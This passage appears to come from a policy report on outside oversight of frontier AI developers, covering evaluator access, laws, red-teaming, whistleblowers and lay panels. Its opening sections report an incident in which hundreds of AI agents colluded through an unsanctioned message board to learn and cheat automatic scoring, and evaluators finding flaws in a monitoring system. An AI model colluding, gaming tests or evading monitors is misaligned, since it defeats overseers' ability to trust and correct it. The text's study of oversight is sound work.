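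The additional data mattered because the team's first sample was skewed. It contained about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Agents found that way were more likely than others to have joined the attack, so the sample was a poor guide to how typical their behaviour was. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board at the centre of the incident. To check whether any agents were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to an agent in their records. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, about five of the 100 would have had no match. The investigators concluded that their records covered well over 95% of the relevant activity.

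This was enough to establish the main facts. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Many recognised that their actions were outside their task but joined in anyway.

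Other findings are less certain. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model, and had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems. The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and could have lied undetected.

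OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were any good. Those questions matter most for preventing another incident. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test the planned remedies, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

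OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and could not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

It is hard to tell what the outside investigation changed. The Jerusalem Post reports that the figure of more than 700 agents was new to the public. It also reports that a coalition of American states had written to OpenAI earlier that month to demand transparency, and that OpenAI had said the previous week that it would slow down model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The letter and the slowdown both came before the investigators published their report, so its publication can't have caused either, though OpenAI's managers may have seen drafts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI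 safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may well contest that. The outside investigators had agreed not to ask certain questions, including whether the incident was part of a pattern.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched in its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, under an agreement that barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra gives outsiders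 more to rely on, because SecureBio itself tested the repaired model and reported doing so.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

Both exercises were temporary, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a more permanent arrangement. In the past, evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. Many of the risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

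In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. The companies have since carried out these pledges quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological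 weapons, is in the first.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

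| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and safety documents |
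| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce does not think its arrangement with OpenAI fulfils Altman's promise, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can also appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has formal authority and will get the unredacted report, but it has no stated duty to act on the findings or to reply in public.

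In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

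Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This reasonably protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also means that a worried employee's account of an undocumented meeting may never reach the public.

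Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats evaluators' right to explain the conditions and limitations of their work as essential. This right lets readers discount a reassuring report according to how much the evaluators could not see, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

By the beginning of December, the pledges had produced access and agreements but few findings. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, continuing a series it had begun before the pledge. Transluce's team was not due to start until early December.

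### How binding are the laws and accords?

A company can end a voluntary pilot at any time. On 29 September 2026, at the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised independent external auditors or evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord is a weaker standard for OpenAI to be compared against than Altman's promise, because it doesn't mention the employee-like access that he promised.

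State law can go further by requiring outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, so that a developer can't drop them when they become inconvenient. California's registry addresses a different weakness, the lack of any agreed list of qualified auditors. A registry helps with independence if companies must choose from it and auditors can be removed for shoddy work, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to commission an audit. Neither measure does much for the public if the developer picks the auditor, sets the questions and keeps the report private.

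Not all companies resist binding rules. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents. A firm that already pays for outside scrutiny has an obvious interest in its rivals having to do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how much. The AI Act is stricter. It allows the European Commission to demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers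 are much closer to the FDA's than any arrangement an evaluator has negotiated with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Government evaluators and scientific panels

Elsewhere, government testers mostly depend on the companies' consent too. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but later combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says the collaboration led to stronger safeguards.

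This account comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to report a success, but it suggests why companies tolerate government testers. CAISI's specialists gave OpenAI free, skilled help with a problem it wanted to solve. A finding that a model should not be released at all would strain the relationship more, and neither body can legally block a release.

Scientific panels are less directly involved with AI companies. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, so AI companies have no vote on who sits. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It has no special access to unreleased models.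 It can help a government without its own experts follow the subject, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a particular company ran a particular test properly.

The EU's scientific panel has a narrower job and much more leverage. It has up to 60 independent experts, who advise the Commission's AI Office. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The alert must identify the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the panel's suspicion. The Commission can then use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model and, in a serious case, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

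An alert does not compel the Commission to do any of that, but it makes inaction more awkward because officials can no longer say that nobody warned them. The panel's main difficulty is that it needs some evidence to justify an alert, while the best evidence may be inside the company until an alert leads the Commission to ask for it. A developer's own reports, published tests and whistleblowers could provide some initial evidence.

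### Testing by anyone who turns up

Public red-teaming, in which members of the public try to make a model misbehave, needs no privileged access. The largest early event was at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, where about 2,200 people attacked models from eight companies and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop, and the challenges ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to state a falsehood about a politician.

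Having many varied testers helps, because people with different languages and jobs try things that a security team would not think of. The method suits faults that show up in a short conversation. A tester with 50 minutes at the Las Vegas hackers' conference could not have found out whether a model would cover up its own misconduct over several days of work on a company's servers. People who attend hackers' conferences are also not representative of the public.

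Independent testers also face a legal risk, because a company's terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Software security already has such protections, along with reporting channels and rewards for finding bugs. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence helped run the Las Vegas event, objected at the workshop to companies writing and grading their own tests. Safe harbours would let more people write tests, but outsiders could still test only what the company has released.

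### Employees

A company's own researchers know far more than any outside expert, and they can sometimes tell when a reassuring document leaves something out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements that threatened to take away departing staff's shares if they criticised the company, but only after journalists exposed the agreements.

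"Pacing the Frontier" is a more recent employee letter in the same tradition. Letters like these carry weight because the signatories have seen the work. But confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from including supporting evidence, so readers must decide how far to trust the signatories.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law forbids the company to punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't among the listed recipients, so an OpenAI researcher who confides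 in an evaluator such as Apollo can't rely on SB 53 for protection.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and thezvi reports that this was ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its four agreements, he wrote that Altman's September promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, and Korbak, as a former employee, may be bitter. But even a justified dismissal could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

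### Are evaluators chosen by a company captured?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be polite if it wants to be invited back, because it can't do its work without access.

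Commercial ties make this worse. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against ties of this kind. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may matter little to the firm as a whole, but they may matter more to the people whose careers depend on the joint business.

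The usual reply is that evaluators need the companies' cooperation because only the companies have the models. There is also decent evidence that evaluators chosen by companies can be blunt. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, which suggests that it wanted more than praise. METR's work at OpenAI has been similarly critical.

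So METR, at least, does not seem to write what the company wants to read. It is harder to dismiss the concern that the company influences evaluations mostly by choosing the questions, which an honest evaluator can't correct for by answering them well. The Hugging Face investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose or whether the remedies would work. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which is arguably the first thing an auditor should check. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but got a single training run.

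Evaluators have some ways to resist this. They can agree on common minimum terms, so that a company can't hire whichever of them asks for least. They can also publish what they asked for and did not get, as Transluce has promised to do, or examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A company that refuses to join such an exercise is more conspicuous than one negotiating alone.

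Air accident investigation suggests that investigators can work with companies and remain independent when the law sets the terms. Manufacturers and airlines take part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigations because they understand their aircraft best, but the board sets the questions, can issue subpoenas and writes the findings. Its recommendations are not binding, though the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for refusing any. The investigators at OpenAI needed similar help from company staff but had no subpoena power and no right to a reply.

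## Which decisions suit lay people, and which need experts?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to reconstruct what about 1,200 AI agents had written to one another. Forty people chosen by lottery could not have done that in six days, and probably not in six months. But they could have judged how much risk OpenAI may impose on other companies while it tests its models' hacking skills, a question on which the investigators had no special authority.

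One proposal for using citizens' assemblies in AI governance splits the work into four tasks along these lines:

- An assembly states society's values, including how much risk people will accept and for what benefits.
- Experts diagnose technical incidents.
- Officials choose the response to an emergency, within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.
- An assembly reviews afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

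This is a good starting point, but each assignment needs some repair.

An assembly can state values usefully only if it has a real choice to make. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be safe and helpful, and a company could cite that agreement to support almost any release. The French climate convention was more useful because its members had an emissions target and had to decide which sacrifices to make to meet it. An assembly on AI would need experts from the start to explain what a stricter safeguard would prevent and which legitimate uses it would block.

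Experts should diagnose what went wrong in an incident, but lay people can help decide what the investigation covers. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Lay people could have insisted that it do so, even if they couldn't have assessed the safeguards themselves. People affected by an incident may also know things that investigators don't. If an agent gets into a hospital's database, the staff can say which altered records would lead to the wrong treatment.

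Emergencies involve decisions with different deadlines. When an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot in September, the training run stopped within hours, too soon for a lay body to contribute usefully. But OpenAI's wider pause lasted 11 days, which would have been long enough for a standing panel to consider the terms of the restart.

Review suits lay people because, much like a jury, they have to decide whether a company kept its promises and acted reasonably on what it knew. However, any gaps in the experts' diagnosis will carry over into the panel's review. The panel will also tend to judge a decision more harshly if the outcome was bad, so it needs a record of what the decision-makers knew at the time. The people who set the original limits have a stake in them, so a new panel that can call some of them as witnesses would probably do better.

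### Setting a risk threshold

A risk threshold is the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Setting one involves value judgments that are hard to separate from the technical facts, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a model is good at biology, and its developer must choose between ordinary safeguards and strict filters. Experts estimate that with ordinary safeguards there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths a year. Strict filters would cut the chance of an attack by 90%, which would reduce the average to one death a year. But they would also block many legitimate researchers, and the experts think the resulting delays to new treatments would cause five deaths a year. Strict filters would therefore lead to fewer deaths overall, six a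 year instead of 10.

The estimate of the attack risk is the shakiest number here, and the answer depends on it.

| Yearly chance of an attack with ordinary safeguards | Average deaths, ordinary safeguards | Average deaths, strict filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,800 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 5.2 |

If p is the yearly chance of an attack, the two options break even when 10,000p = 1,000p + 5, or when p is 1 in 1,800. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack very precisely, so a reasonable range could easily include values above and below that threshold, which favor different options.

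Experts can narrow the range by testing what the model adds to a novice's abilities, trying to get past the filters and asking researchers which work the filters would block. Even a perfect estimate would leave some questions open. The sum treats 10,000 deaths in one attack as no worse than 10,000 deaths spread over many years, and plenty of people would disagree. It also ignores who bears the risk. The victims of an attack, the patients waiting for treatments and the developer's shareholders are mostly different people, and the victims might never have used the model.

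*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives a simpler example. Analysis cannot determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so the choice depends on how one thinks people should share risk.

Deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt is also partly a value judgement. According to the National Academies, the standard statistical assumption in risk analysis is that an activity is safe until someone proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. An AI threshold has to include some rule for cases where evaluators disagree, as two outside evaluators did about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities.

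A lay panel couldn't correct the estimate of 1 in 1,000, but it could say whether it would accept the filters as protection against the worst case even if they would probably cause more deaths than they prevent. Experts would then have to turn that preference into a threshold score on a particular test. They would need to include a safety margin because tests can miss what a model can do, and the size of that margin also depends on how cautious people want to be. The panel should therefore review the draft threshold before anyone adopts it.

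### Framing the question before the analysis

The US National Research Council once drew a much sharper line between science and judgement. In 1983 it treated the summary of a risk for decision-makers as the last step of a scientific assessment, which needed very little judgement. The 1996 committee called this view seriously deficient and proposed an "analytic-deliberative" process. Analysis means answering factual questions by rigorous methods that other experts could repeat. Deliberation means discussing what matters, what the findings mean and what to do. The process goes roughly like this:

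1. Officials, experts and the people affected work out what decision they face and which possible harms they care about.
2. Experts analyse those harms.
3. The whole group discusses the results, which may expose a missing fact or suggest a new option.
4. Experts do further analysis, and the group repeats the cycle until it understands the risk well enough for the decision.

The public comes in at the first step because even an excellent study can waste a lot of money if it addresses the wrong question. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic by-product of incineration, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. Much of the argument was about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. But officials deciding whether to permit an incinerator also have to consider other chemicals and other illnesses, and residents may care most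 about whether a town with several toxic sites should get another one. The government likewise spent billions studying whether radioactive waste would leak from a proposed store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while opponents wanted to know why the country needed a permanent store yet, and why it should go in a state with no nuclear power plants. The National Academies quote an earlier review of the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, which concluded that the public should help define the scope of a risk assessment.

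The process worked better for drinking water. In 1992 and 1993 the EPA negotiated limits on the by-products of chlorine and other disinfectants with groups that had an interest in the rule, and a technical committee analysed the risks for them. The negotiators found that they knew too little about untreated water in different regions to set a limit with confidence. They proposed a provisional limit and a second rule requiring large water systems to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limit within a few years. Thresholds for AI could work the same way, with a provisional limit, a list of evidence that developers must gather and a date for revision. That date would have to be months away, because several generations of models appear within a few years.

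The 1996 report's evidence has limits. The water negotiators were interested parties rather than people chosen by lottery. The National Academies acknowledge that many of the report's examples were never carefully evaluated, that nobody has clearly defined success for each part of the process, and that there are legitimate concerns about its practicality. Contributors to a 1998 exchange in *Human Ecology Review*, which includes Bradbury's *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, faulted the report for not fully explaining how involving citizens improves the science. That criticism seems fair, but the case for letting the public help frame the question is much stronger, because experts on dioxin have no particular way of knowing what worries an incinerator's neighbours.

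### A regulator with a lay majority

Britain has given a mostly lay board legal power over a contested technology for 35 years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. The health secretary appoints all its members, for up to three years at a time. Its founding Act of 1990, in the schedule headed *The Authority*, bars doctors and anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or funded research on them, from serving as chair or deputy chair. People from these groups must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats. Nine lay and four professional members attended the board's March 2026 meeting, according to its minutes (HFEA, 2026).

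"Lay" has a narrow meaning here, so a physicist could qualify, as could a nurse who has never worked in the field. HFEA's *Meet our Authority members* describes Julia Chain, who became chair in 2021, as a former managing partner of a large law firm. HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 24 January 2018* (2018) records that a bishop attended. Ministers choose accomplished people, much as Cambridge's city manager did for his review board. The HFEA is therefore evidence that non-specialists can govern a technical field, but it is weaker evidence about people drawn by lottery.

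Under HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the board keeps control of policy and of the code of practice for clinics. It delegates routine licensing to an executive panel, and complex or controversial cases to a licence committee. A scientific committee with some lay members meets three times a year to follow new research, according to HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)*.

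The HFEA also divided the work between experts and the public when Britain considered mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses part of a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on a serious disease. A scientific panel reviewed safety and effectiveness in 2011 and again in 2013 and 2014. Separately, ministers asked the HFEA in January 2012 to find out what the public thought. HFEA's *Mitochondria replacement consultation* used deliberative workshops, a representative survey, an open questionnaire, public meetings and a focus group of patients. Parliament approved the technique in 2015. A fourth scientific review followed, with the final decision left to the board (HFEA, 2016). The HFEA assesses each application individually, and eight babies have been born. This division kept public opinion from deciding the safety review, though it took about four years to get from the first safety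 review to Parliament's vote.

The HFEA's safety record looks good. Multiple births, the biggest risk of IVF to mothers and babies, have fallen from a high of 28% in the 1990s to 4%, a fall the HFEA credits to regulation. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) reports incidents in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25. But these are the regulator's own figures, and medical techniques have also improved. The figures also can't show that a board with an expert majority would have done worse.

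The HFEA's most prominent critic is probably Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, who told the House of Lords that the regulator was "no longer fit for purpose". Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records his complaint that inspectors praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although he had changed nothing they had praised. He blamed a change of inspectors, and said some of the new ones were jealous competitors in private practice. He also said the HFEA couldn't tell him how many frozen eggs end up as embryos. His criticisms are serious, but they concern inspection and data, and the inspectors he objected to were experts.

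Other weaknesses come from the law. The HFEA can suspend or remove a clinic's licence but can't fine it, so its main sanction may hurt patients mid-treatment. It has no power over online companies that arrange treatment at licensed clinics, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024. Parliament last amended the Act itself in 2008. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026) reports that the government won't pursue reform in the current session. An AI regulator with a lay majority would have the same problem much sooner if it needed a new Act for every change in the industry.

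### Competence

Many people doubt that lay members can understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, told the Lords that her school hadn't taught her the "facts of life". She said this didn't matter, because her job was to explain the science and the ethical problems in language everyone could follow. But she is not a neutral judge of her own performance, and as chair she had expert colleagues and a permanent staff, which is far more help than a citizen gets at a weekend assembly.

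Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, ask what lay participants need to know. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they distinguish being "tutored" from being an expert. Tutored participants learn why a scientific question came to matter and what other citizens value, but they don't have to pass a test on the facts. If they then say they can contribute, organisers should let them. Durán and Pirtle apply this to forums on space exploration held for NASA in 2014, and conclude that the organisers should have explained more of the history behind the interest in Mars.

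The first half of this standard is sensible, because people setting a risk threshold should know why companies introduced thresholds and who has argued for moving them. Trusting participants to say when they are ready is riskier, because people often don't know what they have missed. It would be better to test whether they can explain the strongest case against their own view, and to let experts correct factual errors, as the Danish conferences did.

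Experts also have blind spots. The National Academies note that studies of drunk driving that concentrate on drivers draw attention away from the design of cars and roads, even when each study is sound. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors who worked on clinical trials got the US drug regulator to re-examine its assumptions about testing and allow faster procedures in some situations. The activists lacked the usual credentials, but they weren't typical lay people, because they had a stake and had learned a great deal.

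The hardest part of the objection to answer is that lay people may not notice when an expert misleads them. Specialists have a lot of power over lay people when hazards are hard to see or appear years later. A panel on AI therefore needs experts who disagree with one another and money to hire its own adviser, as the Cambridge board could. Otherwise it would mostly be judging how convincing the company's staff were.

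### Speed

France's climate convention took nine months, and frontier developers sometimes release new models less than nine months apart. This rules out calling a new assembly for each release, but a standing panel whose members already know the subject might still be feasible.

The HFEA has procedures for making decisions at different speeds. Its board normally meets at least six times a year. Between meetings, the chair can email members a written resolution and give them at least three days to respond. It passes if at least a third of the members reply and most of those who reply approve. In an emergency, the chair and chief executive can act alone, but the chair must first try to get members' views, and they must report what they did to the next meeting. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the model's launch, so a panel with a three-day procedure could have given one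 opinion on the preliminary findings and another on the repair.

For faster decisions, a lay panel can set bounds in advance. It could decide which events trigger emergency powers, such as a model reaching a network it should not have access to. It could also decide what the company or a regulator may do without asking, how long those measures last, and what has to happen before normal work resumes.

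The bounds should usually give wide powers to stop something and narrow powers to release it. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The panel should also decide in advance how to handle exceptions, such as when switching off a system that hospitals rely on could hurt patients.

Bounds set in advance can fail if the definition of an emergency is loose. The HFEA defines an emergency as any situation in which a decision can't wait until the next ordinary meeting. That definition can work for a public regulator, but an AI company racing a competitor could claim that almost any release met it, so the panel's rules would have to explicitly exclude commercial deadlines. The rules will also miss some events that nobody foresaw, and for those the best available check is a prompt review by people who can change the rules.

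### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of an unpatched security flaw, could help an attacker. Rivals would also like to see training methods. The HFEA deals with a milder version of this problem. The public can attend its ordinary meetings, but the board may begin with a private session on legal or commercially sensitive matters.

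Lay people can often decide without seeing the dangerous details. To choose between ordinary safeguards and strict filters in the example above, a panel needs the estimates, the uncertainty and the main reasons for disagreement, but not instructions for making a pathogen. SecureBio didn't have to print hazardous requests to tell the public how rarely an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had refused them.

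Sometimes a summary isn't enough, especially when the dispute is about whether the company's summary is honest. A small group of lay members could then go through security checks, sign confidentiality agreements and read the underlying material. Jurors in American criminal trials can already see classified evidence without a security clearance, though the judge may first let the government replace the most sensitive parts with a summary. But a courtroom is much more controlled than a company's servers, and jurors don't come back month after month, so the comparison supports the principle of trusting lay people with secrets more than any particular design.

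The few lay members who are cleared will be less representative than the panel they came from, because vetting may exclude people with foreign relatives, debts or a criminal record, and others will refuse it. Members who spend months with a company's staff may also start to think like them. Fixed terms would help with that, as would a second lottery among all the panel members willing to be vetted.

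The other members still have to trust the cleared group's account of what it saw. The group should therefore answer questions written by the whole panel, such as whether the test results support the company's public claim, and say which documents it asked for and did not get. If its members disagree, they should be free to say so even when they can't disclose the evidence behind the disagreement.

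## What have the AI companies' own public-input programmes changed?

The programmes that AI companies have run mostly ask people how a chatbot should behave, and company staff then decide what to do with the answers. Outsiders can trace only small changes to these programmes, mainly one principle in the training of Anthropic's Claude and some clearer wording in OpenAI's Model Spec. No lay panel has yet been cleared to read a developer's confidential test results.

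### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

Anthropic has trained Claude partly by a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares draft answers against a written list of principles and learns to prefer the ones that fit better. Anthropic's staff originally compiled the list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tried letting the public write it. Anthropic said it wanted a constitution based on the preferences of many people who did not work there. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

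1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because including them had produced poor data in a pilot.
2. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The team supplied 21 statements to start with. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. In all they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
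3. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it thought a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.
4. It kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. It trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

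Participants did not hear from experts or discuss anything with each other, so the exercise was closer to a survey whose respondents helped write the questions than to a citizens' assembly.

The team measured support with a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agreed with would score only 0.38, even though, if the larger group made up two thirds of participants, about 77% of all participants agreed with it.

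*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. A minority large enough to form one of the two groups could block a statement, but a smaller or more scattered minority could not. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because it thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. The cut-off therefore did not reflect how much consent a rule needs.

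Some of the statements the team rejected as irrelevant would be relevant today. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, so the statement would now raise a serious question about surveillance and trust.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and described good behaviour more often than bad. The resulting models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and maths, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard stereotype test. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

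The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard one, by 2 or 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give a political opinion. If they are right, people don't necessarily want a chatbot to share their views, and developers can't learn how people want it to behave just from polls of their political opinions.

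The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and because there was only one model for each constitution, some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants also voted on each statement separately, which left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted.

### What reached Claude

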